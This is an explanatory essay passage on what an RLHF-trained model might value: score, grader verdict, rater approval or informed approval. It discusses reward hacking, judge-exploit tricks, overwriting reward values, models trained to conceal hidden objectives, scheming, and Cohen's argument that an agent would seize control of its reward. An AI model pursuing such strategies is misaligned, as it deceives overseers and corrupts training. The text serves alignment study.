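# What an approval-seeking AI values: the score, the grader's verdict, the rater's approval or informed approval

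## From a rater's opinion to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when they can recognise what they want, such as a clear explanation or a tactful refusal, but cannot write a rule for it. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. It is now one of several stages that turn a language model, a network that at first only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions.

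Training of this kind favours outputs that people approve of, so a capable model might come to value approval for its own sake, and not only the good work that usually earns it. "Approval" could mean a number inside the training software, the judgement of whatever produced that number, a person's attitude, or the attitude that person would have if they knew more. These usually rise and fall together, but when they differ, a model that values one of them will behave differently from a model that values another. Following a single opinion from the person who forms it to the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model responds, helps show where these differences can arise.

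Suppose a user asks an assistant for a program that totals a shop's daily orders. The program runs, reads well and comes with a confident explanation, but its total is wrong on any day with a refund. A rater, a human who evaluates outputs for training, may not notice the error. Something close to this happens in practice. A 2025 revision of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) added a description of an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which more RLHF made language models better at convincing people that false answers were correct.

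### From the rater to the reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preferences from human raters and train a second network on those preferences. Finally, they use the second network to improve the language model.

Typically the rater reads a prompt and two candidate outputs, forms an attitude to each output, and records a comparison, usually on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so that raters could not declare a tie. Training commonly uses only which output won, so a strong preference and a slight one are treated the same. The rater's attitude may also rest on things the developer never meant to reward. Lambert mentions raters' preference for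 long answers, certain formatting, a good opening, and answers that agree with them.

A pile of comparisons covers only the outputs that raters happened to see. To judge new ones, developers fit a reward model: a network that learns from many human comparisons to predict which output a rater would prefer. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into one number, $r(x,y)$, for an output $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these numbers to choices:

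$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under this formula, the probability that a rater prefers the first output depends only on how far its number exceeds the other's. Equal numbers give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the output the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. This quantity is large whenever the reward model gives the rejected output a much higher number than the chosen one.

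Because only the differences between the reward model's numbers matter, adding the same amount to all of them changes no prediction, and no particular value means "good". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the reward model as a proxy rather than a measuring instrument. In this view, its number reflects whatever features the annotators were responding to in the kind of answers they saw. If raters regularly overlook the refund fault, the reward model learns to rate programs with the fault about as highly as programs without it.

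### From the score to the weights

In the last step, the assistant answers new prompts, and the reward model scores the answers with no person reading them. Each prompt with its answer is one episode, the set of actions that share one reward. OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT, the model whose methods ChatGPT inherited, with comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and another 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

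The aim of the training process is to raise the average score, $J(\theta)$, of a model with weights $\theta$. The basic policy-gradient update moves the weights in this direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives output $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in the weights that would make that output more likely. $R$ is the score. The baseline $b$ is a reference score, such as the average for other outputs to the same prompt. It makes the estimate less noisy without changing its direction on average. Each training step samples an output, compares its score with the baseline, and makes the output more probable if it scored higher or less probable if it scored lower, in proportion to the gap.

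The average score is a sum, over possible outputs, of each output's probability times its score. The weights affect the probabilities but not the score that a given output gets, so only the probabilities need to be differentiated. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ then turns the result back into an average over outputs that the model samples. The calculation doesn't depend on how the score $R$ was produced, so a careful expert, a careless one and a broken script have the same effect on the weights if they return the same score.

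Developers often alter that number before using it. Most often they subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, though Lambert notes that many recent recipes for training models to reason leave this out. Either way, the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely, but it may or may not also leave the model aiming at the score.

### Graders that are not people

The update needs only a number, which doesn't have to come from people. A grader is whatever turns an output into a score: a learned reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a test script. *RubricHub* (2026), which presents a dataset of grading criteria, describes how the source of the score has changed. Early work relied on human comparisons. Developers then added rewards based on results a computer can check, such as whether code passes its unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behaviour)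 or whether a mathematical answer is correct. More recently, they have turned to rubrics for open-ended tasks with no answer to check. Today, a test script would often grade the order-totalling program, and if no test included a refund, the faulty version would get full marks.

Language models also replace the human raters who supply the reward model's training data. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model picks the better of two answers using a written principle, and the reward model learns from those choices. Price is a large part of the appeal. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs about a dollar or more and an AI one less than a cent. He describes human data as noisy but not strongly biased, and AI data as consistent but prone to systematic error. He also reports that companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, so human raters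 have not been fully replaced.

With a rubric, judging an output and scoring it become visibly separate steps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each prompt comes with a weighted list of desirable and undesirable criteria. A language model decides whether the output meets each criterion. A formula then adds the weights of the desirable criteria the model judged met and the undesirable ones it judged unmet, and divides by the total weight to give a score between 0 and 1. The rubric alone does not determine what training produces. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), using a different language model to apply the same rubric led to a different trained model.

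### Four candidates for the target

A model's target is what it values for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Three of the candidates are steps in turning a rater's opinion into a training signal: the rater's approval, the grader's verdict and the score.

The score is the number the training process uses directly to update the model's weights. The step before it is the grader's verdict, which is the judgement the grader gives, or would give, of an output, whether or not anyone records it correctly. People rarely distinguish the two because the reward model's output serves as both in the simplest form of RLHF. But a bug in the rubric arithmetic, or an edit to a stored value, would change the score and not the verdict. The process starts with the rater's approval, which is the favourable attitude a rater actually forms, however it was produced, so approval won by a misleading explanation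 counts fully.

Informed approval is the attitude the rater would have if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. No step between the rater's opinion and the training signal computes it or passes it on, so it affects training only to the extent that real raters happen to be well informed.

| Target | What it makes of the program with the hidden fault |
|---|---|
| The score | The fault matters only if it lowers the number; changing the number directly would do as well as a repair. |
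| The grader's verdict | The fault matters only if this grader would mark the program down for it. |
| The rater's approval | The fault matters only if the rater notices; a reassuring explanation is as good as a repair. |
| Informed approval | The fault matters even if nobody notices, because a rater who knew of it would object. |

At least two of these gaps have appeared in practice. Ngo and colleagues cite language models that learned to write text that the reward model scored very highly but human raters judged to be poor, so the grader's verdict no longer matched the rater's approval. They also describe a simulated claw that was being trained from human feedback to grab a ball. It learned instead to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be gripping the ball. The human supervisors rewarded it, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had known where the claw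 was.

### Ends, means and reward hacking

A model can pursue approval without valuing it for its own sake. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares two employees who both work for good performance reviews, one because he likes getting them and the other because he wants a raise and eventually a nicer house. Similarly, a model might hide the refund fault because the rater's approval is its target, or because it expects a bad mark to lead to retraining that would change some other goal. A model with either motive would act the same way as long as good marks served that other goal.

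*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition is deliberately broad enough to cover both terminal reward-seeking, where the grader's approval is an end in itself, and instrumental reward-seeking, where approval protects or advances something else. The grader can also be a monitor that watches the model after release. Evidence of reward-seeking is therefore not yet evidence about what the model ultimately values, since a model with no interest in approval for its own sake can show it too.

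Reward hacking is different from reward-seeking, although the two often occur together. It means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, whether or not the model thinks about the score. Højmark and colleagues give the example of an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. The agent could have learned this by trial and error, without any idea of a grader. Reward-seeking also occurs without reward hacking, as when a model thinks about its grader at every step, concludes that the tests are thorough, and writes an excellent program for that reason. A model does both if it works out that no test includes a refund and leaves refunds out of the program to save effort.

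### Carlsmith's classification

Carlsmith sorts models that do well in training according to what they aim at. Training-gamers understand how their training works and aim to do well on some component of what he calls the reward process. He calls those that value this performance for its own sake reward-on-the-episode seekers, and those that seek later power for themselves or other AIs schemers. Among models that don't game their training, a "training saint" pursues exactly what training rewards, here a program that totals orders correctly, while a misgeneralised model pursues something closely related, such as programs that run without an error message.

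A model that values approval as an end in itself belongs among what Carlsmith calls reward-on-the-episode seekers, provided it wants that approval only within the episode. His term "reward" covers whatever feedback signal the training process uses to calculate its updates, even if the training is not reinforcement learning. An episode, for him, is roughly the stretch of time over which training actively pushes the model to care about consequences. A model that wanted as much approval as possible over all time would fall outside the class, and if it behaved well in training to gain power for that purpose, Carlsmith would count it as a schemer.

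He treats the class as one because its members are hard to tell apart in training, where the data about the model's behaviour, the evaluation by a human or a reward model, the stored number and the change to the weights are all tightly correlated. But he adds that seekers that care about different components might generalise in very different ways. He calls the subject messy and, after a long footnote, sets aside the choice among the four targets.

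The footnote draws three distinctions that help here. A model might care about the reward it will actually get, or about the reward it would get if someone selected the episode for evaluation. It might care about the evaluation process used during training, or about whatever process is now in use. And it might care about a concrete process in the world, or about what Carlsmith calls a platonic one, such as the opinion of a hypothetical set of evaluators. The score is concrete, while informed approval is platonic and fits awkwardly in the class, because a model cannot tamper with a judgement that nobody makes. Valuing informed approval is also close to sainthood. A fully informed rater approves of the order program because the totals are right, so a model that values informed approval would hand over the same program as a model that values correct totals. They would act differently only if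 informed raters came to want something other than correct totals.

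## The view that the model values the score

Of the four candidates, only the score directly affects the weights, so a model that aimed at the rater's approval or the grader's verdict would sometimes score lower than a model that aimed at the score. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) uses this fact to make the best-known argument that a capable model will end up aiming at reward.

### What every substitute costs

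Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do a scientist's remote work. Alex first learns to predict what it will see next and to imitate people using computers. Magma then trains it with reinforcement learning on tasks from games to business advice, using rewards from human evaluators and automatic measures. She assumes that this makes Alex a good planner that understands its own situation, including what its evaluators look for and where they make mistakes. She compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect grades.

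Such a model could be honest and obedient, which would usually earn high reward. But evaluators with false beliefs reward answers that agree with them. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have lost reward for reporting that the Earth goes round the Sun. Evaluators also respond to charm and the appearance of hard work, and they underrate some harms, so Alex could gain reward by making a supply chain cheaper to run day to day but more fragile in a rare crisis. Cotra uses the phrase "playing the training game" for choosing whichever answer will score best, which earns more reward than honesty in all these cases.

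The same reasoning applies to any substitute for reward, such as pleasing the user or writing correct programs. A model that chooses by reward does as well as one that pursues the substitute when both favour the same output, and better when they don't. For example, a model that wants correct totals will spend effort on handling refunds even if no test covers them. More careful raters would notice mishandled refunds, but then the best strategy would be to look for the mistakes that careful raters still make. Cotra thinks honesty could at best do equally well, and only if developers removed every training situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would earn more reward.

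This comparison assumes the model predicts its reward well. A model that guesses wrongly about its grader can do worse than one that just does the task. One critic of the essay also argued that once a model has reliable habits for doing what people want, little pressure remains to replace them with a concern for reward. Cotra disagreed because she thinks nearly every complex episode offers a small gain from flattery or hiding minor flaws.

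Even if Cotra is right, her argument is about the model's strategy, and she has described herself as agnostic about whether the model would value reward for its own sake. She allows that Alex might have a jumble of other motives, much as evolution selected humans for genetic fitness and left them wanting companionship and prestige. She also doesn't need to decide what "reward" refers to. It could be the number recorded in Magma's datacenter, the act of certain people entering a high number, or those people's belief that Alex is doing well. Only the recorded number is a score, and the belief is close to the rater's approval. She concludes that a sufficiently powerful Alex would do best by seizing control of whatever determines its reward, and she expects this to hold under most readings of "reward".

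### The box and the camera

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne give a reason to expect a model to value the score in particular. The paper concerns agents that learn what leads to reward and plan to get more of it. Cohen discussed the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

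Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. This removes the problem of mistaken raters. Developers point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The developers hope the agent will learn to improve the world.

The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. It might be the state of the world or the number on the box. The box never errs, so these two amount to the same thing here, and Cohen treats them as one hypothesis, the "distal" model. Under the rival "proximal" model, the reward is whatever number the camera sees. So far the camera has always had a clear view, so both models fit the agent's past data $D$ equally well. Bayes' rule then gives

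$$\frac{P(\text{camera} \mid D)}{P(\text{box} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{camera})}{P(D \mid \text{box})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{camera})}{P(\text{box})} = \frac{P(\text{camera})}{P(\text{box})}$$

The first ratio on the right is 1, so no amount of ordinary experience changes the agent's initial odds.

An experiment does change them. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent holds a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because the program reads whatever reaches the camera. The box can affect the reward only through the camera, so the reward will match the camera's input whenever the two differ. An agent that expects to act for a long time has good reason to run this test, since it takes little effort. Afterwards its best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera and prevent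 anyone from interfering. An essay in The Decoder about the argument concludes that the agent would compete with humanity for all usable energy, since more energy could always make the camera a little safer.

Cohen lists six assumptions and discusses ways in which most of them could fail.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. | Narrow tasks that need no such reasoning |
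| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. | Agents built to plan differently; Cohen has designed one |
| It does not start out thinking the box hypothesis far more plausible. | A chess program, for which "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth |
| Experiments cost it little. | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
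| Its possible actions are rich enough to let it take control of its reward. | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, and concerned only with rewards it gets before the operator leaves |
| A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker opponent if winning is possible. | Cohen regards this as fairly clear |

The first four lead to the experiment and to the agent's belief in the camera. The last two are needed only for the conclusion that people would lose control.

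One of the interviewers suggested staging the paper trick during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen considered using a button to do this, but replied that the slightly longer hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button would fit just as well. But he thought enough complications of this kind might lead an agent to dismiss the camera hypothesis, and said he would like people to study the idea.

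The camera's signal also travels down a wire into a memory cell. Cohen accepted that an agent might settle on the memory cell, though it would still have to stop people from switching off the computer. The argument therefore favours the last physical step that the agent can tell apart from the others. In RLHF, the rater roughly corresponds to the box, and the number used in the update roughly corresponds to the memory cell. If the argument applies to RLHF, it supports the view that the model values the score rather than the verdict or the rater's approval.

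I doubt that Cohen's argument carries over to language models. A chat model can experiment only within a single answer, and Cohen himself says that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not behave like the one in his example. His agent also observes its reward, which a language model normally doesn't.

### Whether a model has access to its reward

Training uses the score to update the model only after the model has finished its output, and the score never appears in the prompt. Cohen's interviewers compared this to a breeder who picks the best dog in each litter to produce the next generation. The dogs get better at the task without any dog receiving a treat.

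They were drawing on writers who object to the general claim that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best known of these objections and the closest to a published reply to Cohen. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. He later added that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from scores without learning a model of the world to plan with. The usual algorithms for RLHF are of this kind. Cohen's agent plans using a learned model of what causes reward, so Turner and Cohen could each be right about the systems he has in mind.

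Cohen doesn't think this objection settles the matter. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to find out during play what counts as success, so it must treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and it can tamper with that observation. He also argued in a forum comment that sufficiently advanced agents will probably have to test rival models of what leads to reinforcement or fail at certain tasks. His example for a chatbot is a user who writes "perfect, that's great". But this example somewhat weakens the case that the model values the score, because the chatbot observes a person's expression of approval and could learn to value that without valuing the number that updates its weights.

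He also doubts that a system could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. In his Hear This Idea interview, he suggested that "it just wants to win at chess" and "it is convinced that reward comes from winning at chess" describe the same program. In his terms, the third assumption fails for a model that values its task. Much of the dispute is then about how strongly a model's starting assumptions favour the task over the number.

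Richard Ngo raised a related doubt about Cotra's essay. He expected reward to be a hard goal to learn because it is abstract and has little to do with what a model observes, while human goals mostly concern things people can observe directly. He also found a goal of getting reward oddly self-referential. Cotra replied that it seemed to her that the model basically does have direct access to reward. She could easily imagine an AI system estimating how much reward an episode would get if someone sampled it for training.

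Another participant in the discussion pointed out that when the model makes a choice, the reward for that choice usually doesn't exist yet. The model can see a gold coin on the screen, a finish line ahead or an opponent's king in check, and training can teach it to want these things early on. A model that wants coins may later learn to predict reward perfectly, but it has no reason to start wanting reward instead. On this view, reward would most easily become the goal if the model learned to act on accurate predictions of reward before it learned to care about anything else.

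"Access" to the score can mean receiving it as an input or being able to predict it, and Cotra's argument requires only prediction. A model could want a score it never sees, just as a novelist can want a prize that a jury awards in secret. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but the point about timing remains, because being able to predict reward doesn't make reward the first thing that training reinforces. The answer may also vary with the training set-up. A coding agent that can run the tests that will grade it sees something very close to its score while it works, unlike a chat model writing one reply. Language models are also unusual because they can read about reward long before anyone rewards them.

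### Several numbers called the score

A model that wanted its score could want any of several numbers. Alex Mallen makes a general version of this argument in *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), an essay published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. People find reward-seeking plausible because it is one simple goal that works in every training context and needs no further plan behind it. Mallen argues that the same is true of several neighbouring goals, including being selected for use after training, so this reasoning doesn't favour literal reward over them. He is unsure whether any of these goals will arise, and expects real motivations to be mixtures.

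Some of these neighbours are numbers inside the training software. It may hold one copy of the reward for the update and another in a log for developers to inspect. The two copies normally agree. An output may also consist of many actions, and basic policy-gradient training reinforces each action in proportion to its return, the sum of the rewards from that point on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

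Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If three actions earn rewards of 0.3, 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is 1, their returns are 1.3, 1 and 1. The 0.3 doesn't count toward the second and third returns because it came before those actions. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of the episode. Without discounting, every action then has the same return, and a model that values the return on its current action behaves just like one that values reward on the episode.

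The two differ if developers reward actions individually. A technique called MONA, for example, adds an approval term to each action's return. A model that valued its current action's return would pursue that approval even if doing so led to less reward later in the episode. Redwood Research's essay suggests that such a model might be safer, since taking over the world in one action is nearly impossible, but gives this argument little weight because the model might cooperate with itself across successive actions. The essay also describes this target as less plausible if an action is a single token, the word or part of a word that a language model produces at each step, because so little computation would be available for each choice.

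A model might want the weight updates themselves. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* mentions an AI that wants its behaviour positively reinforced in this sense. This differs from wanting a high score, because reinforcement depends on how far the score exceeds a baseline, such as the average score of other answers to the same prompt. A score of 0.9 against a baseline of 0.9 gives no reinforcement, while 0.6 against 0.2 gives reinforcement of 0.4. This model would prefer the second case, and it would gain by making the other answers worse. Some algorithms also limit how far one training step can change an action's probability, typically to about 20%, so past a certain point a higher score would give the model no further reinforcement.

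A bug that overwrites one number and leaves the others alone would show the difference. The Redwood essay describes a model that values the reward used in the update. It would take the chance to overwrite that value even if its program failed the tests and the logged reward stayed low. The other targets lead to different choices:

| What the model values | A bug that changes only the value used in the update | A bug that changes only the logged value |
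|---|---|---|
| The value used in the update | Exploits it | Ignores it |
| The logged value | Ignores it | Exploits it |
| The return on the current action | Exploits it if it raises rewards from this action onward | Ignores it |
| The change to the weights | Exploits it until a higher value no longer increases the change | Ignores it |

Ordinary training does almost nothing to make a model value one of these targets over another. As long as the logged value equals the value used in the update, a model produces the same outputs and receives the same updates whichever one it values. Cohen's argument favours the number closest to the update, but only for an agent that can tell the numbers apart, and few models will encounter a bug that makes them differ. A model that valued the grader's verdict would have no reason to exploit either bug.

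## The view that it values the grader's verdict

A learned reward model can favor features that none of its raters prefer. Suppose it gives higher scores to answers with three spaces between the words. An AI that valued the grader's verdict would add the spaces even if every human reader disliked them. But it would have no reason to overwrite a logged score, because a false entry doesn't change the reward model's assessment of the answer.

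The triple spaces are a real example. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used language models to propose features that a reward model might favour, then compared pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time. In the batch of political questions where they found this bias, tripling the spaces raised the reward by 0.41 on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for a human judge, preferred the spaced-out version in only 3% of pairs. Adding false details to answers about made-up events raised the reward by 2.52, and Claude preferred those answers about 16% of the time.

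Some of a reward model's quirks come from the raters. Preference data contains a slight skew towards long answers, for instance, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how RLHF amplifies it. Other quirks seem to come from the network itself. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model may favour the writing style of the language model it was built from. The reward model's preferences are fixed once its own training ends, so its verdict on a given answer would be the same whether or not anyone ran the model to get it.

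### Why the verdict is a plausible target

In the last step of RLHF, a reward model grades the answers and no person reads them. A model that aimed at the rater's approval would therefore lose reward wherever the reward model's verdict differs from the rater's. Aiming at the reward model's verdict would avoid this loss. A model with that aim also wouldn't need to represent a number inside the training software, a concept Ngo thought would be hard to learn. It would need only a sense of which texts a grader marks highly, and the reward model grades using only the prompt and the answer.

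### Over-optimisation

Optimising against a reward model can push its verdict away from what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and used those pairs to train and test smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised language models against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

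Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that depend on the proxy and the method. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$, while the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

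Collecting more comparisons improves the true reward, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. When data is the limit, doubling the gain means raising $M to the fourth power$, which, ignoring constants, takes a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation risks improving the grader's verdict without improving the answers.

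However, over-optimisation is weak evidence of what a model values. Best-of-n sampling never changes the language model's weights, yet the gold score still rises and then falls. Selecting outputs by their proxy score is enough to produce this effect, even if no model values the proxy's approval.

### Finding a judge's weaknesses by trial and error

Some language models acting as judges accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of these tricks a model exploits first. Training can reinforce a trick only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates to get the trick's "exposure". With 256 answers per training step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and works 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step,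 compared with about once for a trick that appears in 0.5% of answers and works 90% of the time.

The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in 36 runs, using seven judges. The model exploited its judge in 12 runs. The first trick it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six. A model that knew the judge and wanted its approval would start with the most reliable trick. This model instead adopted whichever trick earned the most rewards early in training. It was unlikely to find the tricks by itself, since they appeared in only 19 of 174,760 answers before the researchers planted them through fine-tuning. The experiment shows that a model can exploit a judge without aiming at its verdict, but a larger model that can reason about its judge might behave differently.

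Other experiments fit the same account. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to a judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature. On instruction-following tasks, the model began exploiting a bonus for certain words around step 116 of training and a bonus for self-praise around step 478. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise was less common in good answers. The model therefore produced the favoured words more often as it learned the task.

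OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case in a released product. A reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. During training, these mentions also increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality, where the reward did not apply. A model that wanted this grader's approval would have no reason to mention goblins in those answers. The spread looks more like a habit, and OpenAI thinks the reuse of model outputs in later training may have strengthened it.

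*Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines reward hacking as learning to cater to the training judge's preferences, which sounds like an aim. But it mainly measures how much higher the training judge scores the model than a stronger judge does, and a model that had learned the opening-brace trick by accident would show the same gap.

### A model trained to please reward models

Stronger evidence that a model values the grader's verdict would be the model doing things it believes a grader likes, even though training never rewarded them. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, built such a model from a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 biases in reward models. According to these documents, reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense, and penalise health answers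 that suggest seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit all but five of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The model also exploited the held-back biases. Training had not rewarded those behaviours, and their link to the rewarded ones was the documents' claim that reward models liked both. Another test introduced new preferences in the prompt and attributed them either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. Over the course of training, the gap between how often the model followed the reward model's preferences and how often it followed the others' grew by 11 percentage points. This suggests that the model had become particularly responsive to reward models, rather than to any preference it read about.

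In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and the same documents. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Their model also exploited the held-back biases, but in the prompt test it showed only a small, statistically uncertain difference between reward models and other sources. When they trained it only to imitate high-scoring answers, it exploited the held-back biases less than after training on the documents alone. They suspect their filter missed some examples in which a held-back bias applied and the answer ignored it.

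The replication team also published examples of their model explaining its behavior. Before concealment training, when a user asked why it kept giving probabilities as odds as well as percentages, the model blamed biases in reward models, which it said don't reflect human preferences. It cited an Oxford study invented for the documents. It also denied having any internal rule, so it described the habit as a side effect of training rather than something it wanted. After concealment training, it called the odds "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". Neither explanation is good evidence of what the model valued, because the first came from the documents and concealment training encouraged the second.

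Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate their model without telling them its aim. The three teams with access to its weights and training data identified the aim, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. The researchers also asked the model to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, which revealed information about reward-model biases in 11.4% of samples. This method almost never worked on the replication after concealment training. But Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that was active both when their model exploited very different biases and when it read the documents, which suggests that one mechanism produced many of the behaviours.

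These experiments show that a language model can learn to pursue what it believes reward models favour, but not that ordinary training would teach it to do so, because the researchers supplied the beliefs and chose training examples that exploited the biases. In the replication, many of those examples came from a model explicitly instructed to maximise the reward model's score. The experiments also can't show whether the language model values the verdict or the score, because the documents treat a reward model's judgement and its rating as the same thing.

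### Whether "the grader" is one thing

Different tasks have different graders, so the verdict of one reward model would be a poor guide to most tasks. For example, triple spaces might earn a high score from one reward model, but they would not help a program pass its tests. The verdict could explain a model's behaviour across all tasks only if it meant a favourable judgement from whatever is grading the current task.

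Language-model judges have enough in common to make this idea useful. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares models trained against a weak judge and a strong one on medical and scientific questions. It checks how often a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected criteria that each judge had newly counted as met. The rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Both judges still made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They often accepted half of a two-part requirement, gave credit for claims the answer only implied, or accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the right claim.

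A model could therefore learn what language-model judges tend to let through, though specific tricks transfer less reliably between judges. In the audit by Lyu and colleagues, one judge accepted the opening brace on 63% of problems, while the model it was built from accepted it on 13%. Another judge accepted each of the 14 tricks on at most 0.4% of problems.

Test scripts are harder to fit into this view. A script without a refund test passes the faulty order program whatever explanation comes with it, whereas a language model judge reading the same program might give credit for a reassuring comment about refunds. The script and the judge are alike mainly in that both determine the score, so a model that learned to value "the verdict" across both might be hard to distinguish from one that valued the score. The model might also have no general concept of a verdict. Højmark and colleagues suggest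 that a model may go by user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason explicitly about graders only on tasks that resemble its training environments.

A model that valued a good verdict from whatever grader was in use would also prefer a lenient grader. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on examples of reward hacking that included choosing favourable graders and writing its own reward function. These strategies would help a model that valued a good verdict from any grader, but not one that valued the verdict of one fixed grader.

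### Whether the distinction from the score matters

One objection is that it makes little practical difference whether a model values the verdict or the score, because the model would act differently only when the recorded score was wrong, which rarely happens.

Developers sometimes make the verdict and the score differ on purpose. Suppose a judge gives a long answer 0.8 and a short one 0.7, and the training software then subtracts 0.2 from the long answer for its length. A model that valued the verdict would write the long answer, while a model that valued the score would write the short one. Counting the length penalty as part of the grader would remove this difference, but counting every adjustment that way would make the verdict and the score match by definition, except when something went wrong.

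How often the record is wrong also depends on what the model wants. A model that values the score has a reason to make the record wrong if it can, as in Redwood Research's example of a model that overwrites the reward used in its update. The rarity of such errors in past training is therefore weak evidence that they will be rare when an agent can edit the training software. A model that valued the verdict would leave the record alone, but this would reassure developers only if the model valued the verdict of the grader they built. If it valued the verdict of whatever grader was in place, it could rewrite the test script so that its faulty program passed, and the log would accurately record a pass.

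## The view that it values the rater's approval

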